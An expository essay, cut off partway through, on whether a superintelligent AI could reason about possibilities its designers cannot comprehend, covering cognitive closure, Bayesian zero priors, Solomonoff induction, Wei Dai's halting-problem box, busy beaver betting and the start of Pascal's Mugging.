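# Whether a superintelligent system can reason about possibilities its designers cannot comprehend

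## Stating a possibility and comprehending it

A superintelligent system is an AI that far exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly every intellectual field. No existing system clearly meets that description, and philosophers and AI researchers have not settled whether one could think about things its builders cannot. The builders use human concepts to choose its code, training data and tests. Yet people can already state many possibilities they do not understand, such as a machine that answers questions no computer can answer, a number too large to picture, or a physical theory nobody has thought of. It is unclear whether a system built by people could reason reliably about such possibilities, or at least correctly recognize that it can't, and how its designers would know. Eight cases bear on these questions, and the same few terms can be used to describe them all.

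A possibility is *statable* if somebody can express it in a sentence or a definition. To *comprehend* it, a person must also grasp it well enough to draw its consequences, recognise evidence for or against it, and act on it. Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) gives a good example of the difference. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign, asks why, and is told that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child still can't follow after both players explain how and demonstrate it on the board. Further tests show that the child can follow such explanations only when the position is simple. The child can repeat the sentence "she could have forced mate in four" and knows what every word in it means, but cannot find the first move or tell whether a given reply would have spoiled the plan.

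A patient might read in a hospital letter that his blood test is consistent with a rare disorder he has never heard of. He can read the sentence to his sister, but he can't say what symptoms to expect or which further result would count against the diagnosis. Unlike the child, he lacks a concept, which he can probably acquire in an afternoon. He can already act on the sentence a little by ringing his doctor, so comprehension comes in degrees.

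A reasoner can do four things with a possibility that can be stated. Suppose the child has to say how the game would have gone if nobody had resigned. She *handles* the possibility if she works out the winning line. She *flags* it if she says that there is a forced mate but she cannot see it. This doesn't count as flagging if she could easily have found the mate, because then she has only given up early. She *excludes* it if she never considers the forced mate and predicts the result by counting pieces. She *misreads* it if she thinks "mate in four" means that mate arrives on the fourth move provided nobody interferes, and then explains how to interfere. To an adult who can't play chess, this answer would sound much like that of a child who had understood.

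### Probabilities, and why zero stays zero

Formal models of ideal reasoning describe belief with probabilities, and in such models exclusion has an exact meaning. The reasoner has a *hypothesis space*, the set of possibilities to which it can assign a probability, and a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence. When evidence arrives, the reasoner changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes:

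P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(E | H), the *likelihood*, is the probability of seeing E if H is true. The reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to one. Repeating this as evidence comes in is called Bayesian updating.

Suppose a stranger is tossing a coin, and the reasoner considers two hypotheses: the coin is fair (prior 90%) or it has two heads (prior 10%). The first toss lands heads. Multiplying each prior by the probability of heads gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the fair coin and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the two-headed coin. The probability that the coin has two heads is now 0.1/(0.45 + 0.1), or about 18%. Five heads in a row would bring it to 78%, and ten to 99%.

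Now suppose the stranger has a trick that makes the coin alternate between heads and tails for as long as he likes. The reasoner's hypothesis space doesn't include this possibility, which is equivalent to giving it a prior of zero. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, so the probability that the coin is fair rises to 100%. Even after a thousand perfectly alternating tosses, the reasoner is still certain that the coin is fair and still offers even odds on the next toss. No evidence can raise the probability of the trick, because the rule multiplies its prior of zero and the result is always zero.

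If a reasoner instead starts by giving the alternating trick one chance in a million, taken from the two-headed coin's share, twenty alternating tosses raise that to about 54% and thirty raise it to 99.9%. A tiny prior therefore delays the right conclusion by a few dozen observations, whereas a prior of zero rules it out permanently. The reasoner with the zero prior also gets no warning, since a fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails. Bayes' rule visibly breaks down only when the evidence has probability zero under every hypothesis, because it then has to divide by zero. A person watching the stranger would suspect a trick by the tenth toss, but only because a person can add a new hypothesis halfway through, and Bayes' rule has no step for doing that. An obvious repair is to reserve some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, that the truth is something not on the list,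 and the case of Mercury's orbit will show how well that works.

Reasoning about a possibility requires knowing what evidence to expect if it were true, as well as listing it. The patient with the hospital letter can write down the name of his disorder and give it a probability of 10%. When a second test result arrives, he needs to know how probable that result would be if he had the disorder, and he has no idea. He has a prior but no likelihood, so he can't use Bayes' rule to update the 10%. If he recognizes the problem, he can ask somebody who knows. If he instead borrows the likelihood from a more familiar disease with a similar name, his arithmetic may be correct, but he has misunderstood the possibility and his answer is about the wrong disease.

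### Thoughts that a mind cannot have

The alternating coin was missing from the list by oversight, but some philosophers believe that humans could never list certain truths because human minds cannot form the concepts those truths require. This limitation is called *cognitive closure*.

In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite thinking system has some built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so for human beings there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, point out that this argument does not depend on evolution and applies to any cognitive system. A superintelligent system would then have blind spots too, though Fodor's argument does not settle whether they would be smaller than the human ones or merely in different places.

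Colin McGinn, who coined the term "cognitive closure", gave the usual definition in 1989: a type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to a grasp of it. Dogs, for example, are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks humans are closed to the link between brain and consciousness, among other things. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, find three conditions in his position. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind and not in the world. Our inability to observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because a far cleverer creature in the same place couldn't observe it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, and not for want of time or money. Third, it must be complete. Closure is therefore a much stronger claim than that science has unsolved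 problems.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that people can sensibly suppose that something exists while lacking any concept that would describe it further. He asks the reader to think of people whose mental age stays at nine for life, and who will therefore never be able to conceive some truths. He then supposes that there are beings who stand to ordinary adults as ordinary adults stand to these people. It would be odd to insist that such beings could have no thoughts that adult humans are unable to have. Nagel is arguing against the view that whatever exists must be something humans could possibly conceive. Its defenders, as he presents them, hold that general words like "exists" and "true" cover no more than people's specific ideas about what can exist or be true.

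Edward is not satisfied with this, because Nagel explains why his own picture is the natural one but never states his opponents' reasons for giving it up. Edward offers the chess story instead. The child in it lacks no concept, and someone could write out the whole explanation in terms she knows, but she still couldn't understand it. This seems the better model for AI. A system that learned from human writing will have human vocabulary, so its designers may recognise every word of an explanation and still be unable to follow it as a whole.

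Nagel accused Donald Davidson, among others, of limiting reality to the conceivable. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argues that talk of radically alien ways of thinking makes no good sense. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so a wholly alien scheme would need a wholly untranslatable language. But an observer could hardly tell that the alien noises were a language at all, because speaking involves many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, which are hard to attribute to anyone without translating what they say. An intermediary doesn't help. Suppose that English speakers can translate Saturnian, and that Saturnians claim to translate Plutonian, which no English speaker can understand. The English speakers would have to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnians correctly.

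Davidson then considers whether a scheme might count as alien if it were "largely true but not translatable". He thinks this also fails, because nobody understands truth independently of translation. To say what makes a sentence true, one has to state the condition in a language one knows. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and for a foreign sentence the second half has to be a translation. Partial failures of translation make sense, but only against a large background of agreement. Even then, the interpreter need not conclude that the foreigners have different concepts rather than different opinions.

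Davidson's argument does less damage to the idea of cognitive closure than it may appear to. His conclusion that "we could not be in a position to judge" others to have concepts radically different from ours is about what an interpreter could establish. A child of nine is in no position to judge what adults understand, either. And even if every truth can be stated in human language, the chess story shows that a person may be unable to understand the statement. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) offers another reply, using counterexamples from Davidson's own work to argue that his step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes" relies on an ambiguity. Still, Davidson's argument leaves a difficulty for anyone who hopes to *detect* superhuman understanding. If no one could interpret any of a system's output, its designers would have no grounds for calling it understanding rather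 than noise. Their evidence has to come from systems that are mostly intelligible but opaque in places.

### Tools, colleagues and the form of mathematics

McGinn's critics think he confuses two different failures. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish *representational closure*, being unable to produce the true theory of something, from *psychological closure*, being unable to find that theory intuitive once one has it. Their main example is quantum mechanics. Physicists use its equations to describe accurately how particles behave, but many would admit that they cannot make intuitive sense of a particle in two places at once. A simpler example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can derive the number of its faces, edges and corners, though they may well be unable to picture it.

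McGinn's evidence for closure consists largely of reports of bewilderment ("the head spins in theoretical disarray"), which support only psychological closure. A feeling of understanding is also a poor guide, since Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy made excellent sense to people for centuries and was false.

On the definition used here, the physicist comprehends quantum mechanics despite her unease about what it means, because she can draw its consequences, recognise evidence against it and build devices that depend on it. The child watching chess can't do even the first of these. Vlerick and Boudry show only that McGinn hasn't established that the human mind is closed to some things. They say in a footnote that it may be.

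In the later paper with Edis, Boudry and colleagues go further. They say that arguments for closure nearly always concern a single unaided brain, but people model the climate using writing, mathematics, computers and, above all, each other's help. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the community of physicists does. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago, found a species adapted to medium-sized objects at low speeds, and reported that it would never understand curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since then. So the burden is on pessimists to show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators would ever help. If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to get harder with each step rather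 than stop abruptly.

The historical argument is a good reply to anyone who claims to know in advance where the limit lies. It is a weaker reason for optimism, because the history of science is a record of the obstacles people got past and would not include an obstacle that nobody noticed.

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, grants that tools and culture have greatly enlarged human abilities but doubts that they have added any ability of a wholly new kind. His most interesting evidence is the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Ordinary human conversation has the same form. Either the deepest structure of reality happens to fit a medium people developed for conversation, or people can see only the part that fits.

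Wolpert is concerned with ideas as basic as the idea of a question, which a single-celled paramecium cannot have, so it cannot even conceive of asking about physics. He excludes facts that are merely out of reach, like the number of cells in a particular dinosaur. He also excludes the theorems of Kurt Gödel and others about what mathematics cannot prove, since people can state those limits and reason about them. Mathematicians write about things like infinitely long proofs, but they use finite strings to do it, and in Wolpert's view they only "point at" such things from outside.

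Wolpert raises an objection to his own essay: it is also a finite string of symbols, so by its own argument it may be missing whatever would refute it. He accepts this and compares it with mathematics, where no sufficiently powerful system can prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians go on trusting their theorems. That seems fair. A more serious problem is that the comparison with the ant gives no positive reason to think that something is missing. It shows only that a good fit between mathematics and the known world doesn't prove that mathematics captures everything.

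Wolpert also argues statistically that humans very probably lack the abilities needed to understand reality fully, because every other species that has ever lived lacks them. The argument is crude, as he acknowledges. The evidence that other species lack these abilities is that they cannot understand human science, a test that only humans are certain to pass.

"Pointing at" something may also involve more comprehension than Wolpert allows. Mathematicians prove a great deal about infinite sets using finite strings, and by the definition above that is comprehension, or a good part of it. And if finite strings really are the limit, an AI running on ordinary computers has the same limit, because its programs and data are finite strings. Wolpert does mention machines more powerful than any ordinary computer as a possible way out, and one of these is the subject of the first case.

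He ends by proposing that people ask their successors, who may be artificial, this question. Suppose an AI replies that there are features of reality humans cannot conceive of, and describes one as best it can. Its designers could then state another possibility, but they would comprehend it roughly as well as the child comprehended the mate in four when the players told her about it.

Each case raises two questions, whether the system can comprehend possibilities that its designers cannot, and whether the designers could tell. The designers may use their books, instruments, colleagues and ordinary software, but not the system itself. If the system counted as one of their tools, they would by definition comprehend whatever it comprehended, and the comparison would be meaningless. A system might comprehend more than its designers in a way they could never confirm, or it might persuade them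 that it did when it had only misread the question. In the chess game the test is easy. The players can set the pieces up again, let the child defend as she likes, and mate her in four moves every time. This gives her good reason to believe that they can force mate, even though she still won't understand how.

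## A box said to solve the halting problem

The first case comes from *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), a message that the computer engineer Wei Dai sent to an internet mailing list. Aliens contact the earth and announce that some laws of physics are *uncomputable*, meaning that no computer program could work out their consequences. They also offer a black box that solves the halting problem, which no computer program can do. The box takes one question an hour. The aliens give away one sample and want to sell more at a reasonable price, provided that nobody looks inside. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to buy, but the AI that protects the earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It assigns such boxes a prior probability of zero, so it concludes that the sample got every answer right by chance.

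The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that counts up from 1 will stop if it is looking for a multiple of seven, but will run forever if it is looking for a number below zero. Nobody knows whether it will stop if it is looking for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, because that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. The aliens' box would give the answer in an hour.

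Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program would stop. Suppose somebody has written a program H that reads the text of any program and correctly reports whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Another program, D, could then run H on whatever text it receives, loop for ever if H reports "stops", and stop if H reports "runs for ever". When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports about it. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

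This proof doesn't rule out the box, because D has to contain H, and no program can contain the box, which isn't a program. A program can still answer many halting questions correctly. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 programs from a software-verification competition. The models could answer that a program always stops, that it can run for ever, or "unknown". An "unknown" scored zero, while wrongly saying that a program always stops lost 32 points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, scored just below the competition's winning tool when the scoring counted only verdicts on which ten attempts agreed. In single attempts, the two models answered "unknown" at most 0.5% of the time. But when they correctly said that a program could run for ever, they gave a valid proof only about 41% of the time.

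So the scientists in the story would learn little by testing the box on programs like these, since ordinary software would pass most of the test. They need harder programs whose answers they can still find. If the box's answer is that a program stops, they can confirm it by running the program, though that may take longer than they live. No amount of waiting can confirm that a program never stops, so they need a proof for that answer, and sometimes nobody has one.

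### A prior made of programs

The AI in the story uses a version of the *Solomonoff prior*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, connect it with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence and William of Occam's advice to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps every program that reproduces the data so far and gives the shorter ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter think it arguably formalises ideal inductive reasoning.

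The method represents observations as a string of bits, x. The prior probability of seeing x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits, and unneeded bits at the end of a program don't count. One can picture somebody tossing a coin to write a program and then running it. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts, so it contributes 2^−10. M(x) is the chance that the random program prints something beginning with x.

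To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares the programs whose output matches the bits seen so far. Suppose it has seen four 1s, and only two programs matter. "Print 1 for ever" takes 8 bits and "print four 1s, then 0s" takes 14. The first has 2^6 = 64 times the weight of the second, so the probability of another 1 is 64/65, or about 98%. The lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes them by no more than a fixed number of bits. An equivalent version of the prior mixes rules that assign probabilities, so the hypothesis space also includes "every bit is a fair coin toss".

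Turing proved that no program prints the correct answers to all halting questions. The hypothesis that the box will always be right therefore matches no program, so its weight is zero and stays zero however many correct answers the box gives.

An AI that used this prior exactly would need something like the aliens' box to work, yet it would give zero probability to the box and to machines like itself. To compute M(x) exactly, it would need to know which programs eventually print x and which run for ever without printing it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) traces this difficulty to the halting problem and questions whether people, or any AI they might build, could adopt such a prior. Computers can only approximate it, for instance by limiting how long each program may run.

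### Bigger priors, and what they leave out

An obvious repair is to let the prior's programs consult a halting box. "Ask the box and print its answer" is then a short program, so the aliens' claim gets a reasonable weight. But Turing's proof also applies to programs that can consult the box, so they have a halting problem of their own that none of them can solve. If a second alien civilisation brought a device that solved this second problem, the repaired prior would give it a probability of zero. A prior built on the second device would exclude a third, and so on without end.

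Dai had therefore proposed a set-theoretic prior, which weights an object by its descriptions in the language of set theory instead of by computer programs. This language can express practically all of mathematics. A description of length l, in an alphabet of n symbols, contributes n^(−l), so with 100 symbols, a five-symbol description contributes one in ten billion. A description does not have to say how to compute the object, so "the correct answers to all halting questions" is acceptable, and so are descriptions of the second and third devices' answers.

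By 2005 Dai had found that this prior also excludes a device that can determine whether any given statement of set theory is true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, because one could then construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". The language therefore cannot describe the device, so the prior gives the device a weight of zero. Dai considers such a device very unlikely but not impossible.

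A commenter on Dai's later summary, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, objected that zero is the right answer here. If the device is part of the universe and knows all truths about it, somebody can ask the device whether it is about to answer "no" to this very question, and neither answer is correct. The reply was that the device only has to know truths about set theory, so it never has to report on itself. That seems right, and the box survives Turing's proof for much the same reason. The objector then raised a harder problem, which is that the usual axioms of set theory are true of many different collections of sets, and a statement can be true of one collection and false of another. Unless somebody says which collection the device reports on, "a device that knows every truth of set theory" may not describe a definite possibility, even if it seems to.

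In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), a thread on another mailing list, Dai gave an argument that applies to any prior, whatever machines or languages it is based on. The argument resembles the paradox of "the smallest integer not definable in a given number of words", a phrase that itself seems to define that integer.

Let P be any prior over the whole numbers. At most 10^1000 numbers can have a probability of 10^−1000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed one. All the other numbers fall below that level, and x is the smallest of them. The phrase "the least x with P(x) below 10^-1000" describes x in 36 characters. If defining P takes another 200, the whole description comes to 1,888 bits at eight bits per character, so a prior weighted toward short descriptions should give x a probability of about 2^−1888, or roughly 10^−568. But P gives x less than 10^−1000,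 which is too small by a factor of at least 10^431. If the definition of P is too long for this threshold, a smaller one will work. Changing 10^-1000 to 10^-1000000 adds only three characters and leaves room for a definition of some 400,000 characters. Dai's threshold was vastly smaller than either.

A good objection is that the 36-character phrase is a description but not a program. If P is the Solomonoff prior, no computer can find x from the phrase, so the phrase's shortness doesn't guarantee x a high probability under that prior. Dai answers that nobody can be sure physics rules out a device that finds x and outputs it. His argument therefore rests on the same intuition as the story of the box, that uncomputable things are improbable but possible. Somebody who doesn't share that intuition can conclude that a short description is not always a reason for a high probability. Abram Demski,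 the AI theorist to whom Dai was replying, had already questioned whether length should be the only consideration.

Demski asked whether the argument could do without that assumption, and Dai produced a version that does. One prior *dominates* another if the probability it gives is always at least some fixed fraction, say a millionth, of the probability the other gives. A universal prior ought to dominate every rival. But for any definable P, Dai defines a rival that favours numbers to which P gives very low probability. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the rival gives a probability of 1/3^n to the smallest number whose probability under P is below a threshold that shrinks enormously faster than 1/3^n. P's probabilities for these numbers are smaller than the rival's by a factor that grows without limit, so P doesn't dominate the rival. Defining the rival may take a slightly richer language than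 defining P, and the same construction then works against the rival.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* reports a related limit. It compares seven classes of priors, built from four notions of computability, to determine when one class contains a prior that dominates every prior in another. The 49 comparisons reduce to four basic cases, and in two of them no such prior exists. So a larger class of priors does not always contain one that dominates the rest.

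### What the predictor is guaranteed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, answered Dai's 2009 argument the same day. He defended the Solomonoff prior as it stood, denying that it assumes a computable universe. In his view, its purpose is to predict as well as any computable method. If human reasoning is computable, even a person's reasoning about uncomputable boxes is a program, and the prior's mixture of programs already includes it.

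The guarantee behind this reply uses the *log score*, which gives a predictor a penalty of −log2(q) after each bit, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 50% and two bits for 25%. A prediction made with certainty has no penalty if it is right and an infinite penalty if it is wrong. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums, the total penalty for a sequence x is −log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole of x.

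Now take any computable rival R whose program is L bits long. The mixture includes R with a weight of 2^−L, so M(x) is at least 2^−L × R(x). Taking logarithms gives

cost of M on x ≤ cost of R on x + L

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) both derive bounds of this form. The bounds hold for every sequence of any length, computable or not. If it took a million bits to write down everything a physicist knows and how she reasons, the Solomonoff predictor could never fall more than a million bits behind her. That is reassuring over an infinite future, but less so over the first week, when she might make all her useful predictions.

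Sterkenburg distinguishes a predictor that might be reliable in every computable world from one that might do as well as every computable method in any world, computable or not. The first requires assuming that nature is computable. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who knew of no reason to think nature "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". The second requires assuming only that statisticians are limited to computable methods, and this is Yudkowsky's reading.

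Sterkenburg explains that the predictor with this guarantee is not computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method could replace it. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to be the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. A program can print this sequence, yet the predictor incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern. So every AI that runs on an ordinary computer will fail to learn some pattern that another program could predict perfectly.

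Dai at first agreed that a computable human could not beat the Solomonoff predictor. Twelve days later he used Putnam's construction against the predictor. In this construction, a being with a *hypercomputer*, a machine that can do uncomputable things, simulates the predictor and always chooses the bit to which it gives the lower probability. If the predictor has to name the next bit, it is wrong every time. A simple program that always predicts 0 is right whenever the predictor says 1. This happens again and again, because as long as the predictor says 0, the being chooses 1, until the predictor switches to 1. The program's lead in correct answers therefore keeps growing.

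Yudkowsky replied that the guarantee concerns the log score, on which the predictor does fine. Suppose the rule "every bit is a fair coin toss" has a weight of 2^−10. That rule loses one bit per step, and the predictor's total loss can exceed the rule's by at most 10 bits. Each time the predictor gives only 49% to the bit that comes, it loses 1.029 bits, so it can be this wrong at most 343 times in an infinite sequence. After that its probabilities stay closer to 50%. If the program that always says 0 is taken to give its answers 100% probability, its loss becomes infinite at the first 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a sequence of the same kind. The Solomonoff prior gives the first t bits of that sequence a probability of at most 2^−t, which is no better than tossing a coin.

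Dai and Yudkowsky were each right about the score he had in mind. Counting correct answers treats a probability of 50.001% as certainty, while the log score hardly penalises such a small error. Which score matters depends on how someone uses the predictions. Yudkowsky accepted that an environment could be designed to defeat any given method of making decisions, by always putting the tiger behind the door the method picks, but he asked for an example without a superintelligent enemy.

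Dai offered one based on the *busy beaver* numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any program of size n that eventually stops. These numbers grow faster than any program can compute. A program that could compute them could solve the halting problem by running any program of size n for BB(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped. Dai's sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, BB(2) ones and a zero, BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round the player bets on the next bit. A bet on 0 pays 1 if it is right, and a bet on 1 pays 2^−100 whatever happens.

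After the first few rounds, a person who knows how the sequence works should always bet on 1. She can't compute when the next 0 will come, but she can prove that by then the tiny payments will have added up to far more than 1. The Solomonoff predictor has seen only the bits, so it assigns some probability to the next 0 coming at an easily described point, such as when the run of ones is twice as long as the previous run. It bets on 0 whenever it assigns 0 a probability above 2^−100, and eventually all these bets lose.

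This is a better counterexample, because nobody designed the sequence with the predictor in mind. The person also meets much of the definition of comprehension, since she draws a correct conclusion from an uncomputable sequence and acts on it without calculating any of the probabilities involved. A day earlier, discussing a simpler example of Dai's, Demski called a probability distribution defined by busy beaver numbers "incompletely specified", because one can prove only some facts about it.

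But the predictor loses less than one point per run of ones, because by Dai's own account of when it goes wrong, it makes fewer than 2^100 bad bets between one zero and the next and loses 2^−100 points on each. The number of ones in a run soon exceeds the age of the universe in any unit of time. Dai anticipated this complaint and suggested another sequence in which the gaps between zeros grow slowly. Yudkowsky did not answer in the thread.

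### Sixty correct answers

The log-score guarantee can be applied to the aliens' box. Suppose the predictor's data contain each question, then the box's answer, and later the result of an independent check. Two rules treat the questions and answers the same way and differ only about the checks. One, with weight 2^−40, predicts that the checks will agree with the box, and the other, with weight 2^−10, treats each check as a coin toss. The weights are made up, but it is reasonable to give the coin-toss rule the larger one because it is simpler.

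The odds start at 2^30 to 1, about a billion to one, in favour of the coin-toss rule. Each confirmed answer halves them, because the result had a probability of 50% under the coin-toss rule and 100% under the agreement rule. After 30 confirmed answers the two rules are equally likely. After 60, the agreement rule still has a weight of 2^−40 and the coin-toss rule's has fallen to 2^−70, so the odds are 2^30 to 1 in favour of agreement. At one question an hour, the box can supply 60 answers in two and a half days, though checking them will take longer.

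So a real Solomonoff predictor would behave differently from the AI in Dai's story. It would abandon the theory of pure chance within a few dozen checks and rely on the box whenever a check was going to follow. It would do this without ever giving a positive probability to the aliens' claim that the box solves the halting problem.

Although Dai's AI might be reasoning about what kind of universe it lives in, and not merely about the next bit, luck is still a poor explanation for the box's correct answers. A commenter on Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) suggested that the box could be a very good fake, which reports "stops" whenever there is a proof of it below some enormous length. A program could in principle do this, so the prior gives the fake a positive weight. Each correct answer halves the weight of the luck hypothesis relative to the fake, whose weight is reduced only once,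 for the length of its description. The AI should therefore conclude that the box is an excellent imitation, which could still be worth buying.

A commenter in the same discussion described a question that would expose the fake, which is whether a particular program stops. The program searches every proof up to the enormous length, runs for ever if it finds a proof that it stops, and otherwise stops. If the proof system is sound, no such proof exists, because finding one would make the program run for ever and so make the proof's conclusion false. The program therefore stops, but no proof within the length limit shows that it does. A true halting box answers "stops", and the fake gets it wrong. However, another commenter pointed out that the search would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. The scientists therefore can't check the answer, even though they know which question to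 ask.

In a variant of the story, the aliens sell a sheet of paper instead of a box and claim that it shows the first thousand binary digits of *Chaitin's omega*, named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Omega is the probability that a program written by tossing a coin will stop. Its first n digits settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. To use them, one runs all programs side by side and, whenever a program p of length ℓ(p) bits stops, adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a total. Once the total reaches the number given by those n digits, no program of up to n bits that is still running can stop, because that would push the total above omega. *Omega device* quotes a passage saying that omega "can be known of, but not known", and that a few thousand of its digits, on a small piece of paper, would answer more mathematical questions than one could write down in the whole universe.

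Suppose mathematicians manage to verify some of the digits on the sheet. People will come to trust the sheet, and a Solomonoff predictor that has seen it will learn to predict the verified digits from it, even though omega's digits follow no computable pattern. Similarly, somebody who has a stranger's phone number on a piece of paper can predict every digit as the stranger reads it out. "The next verified digit matches the next printed digit" is a short rule, and the calculation is the same as for the box. With the weights used above, sixty verified digits give odds of 2^30 to 1 that the next one will match. Dai's story of an AI that puts every success down to luck suggests that the predictor will still give only 50% to the next digit being right, which is a mistake if the predictor has seen the sheet.

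The predictor stays close to 50% if the digits arrive one at a time and it has no sheet to compare them with, but then no computable human can do much better. It also stays close to 50% if the mathematicians get stuck early. After twelve verified digits, the coin-toss rule is still favored by 2^18 (about 260,000) to 1. A person might trust the sheet by then, perhaps because the aliens' other claims have all proved true, but the predictor could have those claims in its data too.

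Digit 900 is different because it may never be checked. It is still either correct or incorrect, so a person who believes the aliens may have a true belief about it. The Solomonoff predictor assigns probabilities only to what it will observe, so if no one ever checks the digit, the predictor may contain nothing that counts as an opinion about whether the digit is correct. The person's belief would then never win her a bet, but most people would still say that she knows what the aliens are claiming and the predictor doesn't.

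### Whether a mind can see that its own prior is wrong

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai used cases like this to argue that some possible minds are very capable but can't do philosophy. He described an agent that starts from a prior based on computer programs, updates by Bayes' rule and always chooses the action with the best expected result. He thought such an agent could count as highly intelligent and still be unable to realise that its prior is wrong. He also wondered why humans can do philosophy.

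The commenters disagreed about whether the agent would be stuck. One argued that if a human brain is computable, and a human can become convinced that a halting box exists, then some program in the agent's mixture reasons as that human does. As the box keeps passing its tests, that program should gain weight, and the agent should come to agree with it. Others replied that the agent would only predict that the human would say "this is a halting box", and would consider the human mistaken. The counterargument was that programs lose weight when they make wrong predictions, so any program that expects the box to fail soon drops out.

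The worked example partly supports both sides. The agent will come to expect what the convinced human expects about the next check, because Bayes' rule gives more weight to hypotheses that predict well. But the process never turns the human's sentence about the box into a hypothesis with its own weight, and it gives the agent no way to compare its prior with a better one and switch. So Dai is right that the agent as he defines it will never replace its prior, but this follows directly from the definition. In 2009 he had suggested a possible way out, which was that such an agent might build a hypercomputer and the two together might act like an agent with an uncomputable prior. It is unclear whether the agent would ever see a reason to build one.

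Another commenter asked why, apart from intuition, anyone should side with the human rather than the prior about the alien box. The busy-beaver game gives a partial answer, since the human wins more there and can prove it. But with the box itself, the human and the prior may agree about every check anyone ever makes.

It is also hard to say how intelligent Dai's agent is. With the exact Solomonoff prior, it is an extraordinarily good predictor, but nobody can build it. If a computer approximates the prior, Putnam's argument applies and the agent will miss some computable patterns as well. The example shows that skill at prediction doesn't logically guarantee the ability to criticise one's own assumptions, but it leaves open whether minds that somebody could build tend to have one without the other.

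A language model learns by adjusting its numerical parameters to better predict human text, rather than by starting with a list of hypotheses and a weight for each. That text includes Turing's proof and people's arguments about halting boxes, so the model can explain why the Solomonoff prior excludes the box, which Dai's agent had no obvious reason to do. The model still has blind spots. With its parameters fixed, it is a computable predictor, and for every computable predictor there is a sequence that it never learns to predict. The same is true of a human brain, if brains are computable.

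Dai's inference therefore doesn't apply to language models, but a model's ability to repeat his criticism isn't good evidence that it can find fault with its own assumptions. The distinction between predicting what a person would say and believing it matters even more here, because the model was trained to predict what people would write. Its words can influence the rest of a conversation because they become part of its input, but its parameters don't change until somebody trains it again. A version of the busy-beaver game with an unfamiliar sequence would test the model better than a discussion of priors. A model that had only learned to talk about uncomputable sequences might still bet on 0 whenever the run of ones reached a round number.

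## A threat against more people than anyone can imagine

The Solomonoff prior failed on the aliens' halting box because it gave their claim a probability of zero. A hypothesis with a small positive probability can cause a different problem if the stakes are high enough. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who asks him for five dollars. The stranger says he has magic powers from outside the simulated world they both live in, and threatens to use them to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if Yudkowsky refuses.

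The name refers to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager that even a small chance of eternal life makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky thinks the wager is easy to answer, because one can imagine a rival god for every god, and their infinite rewards arguably cancel. The stranger's threat is finite, so this answer doesn't apply to it.

### What the arrows mean

The arrows are a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. One arrow means raising to a power, so 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat that operation:

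3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

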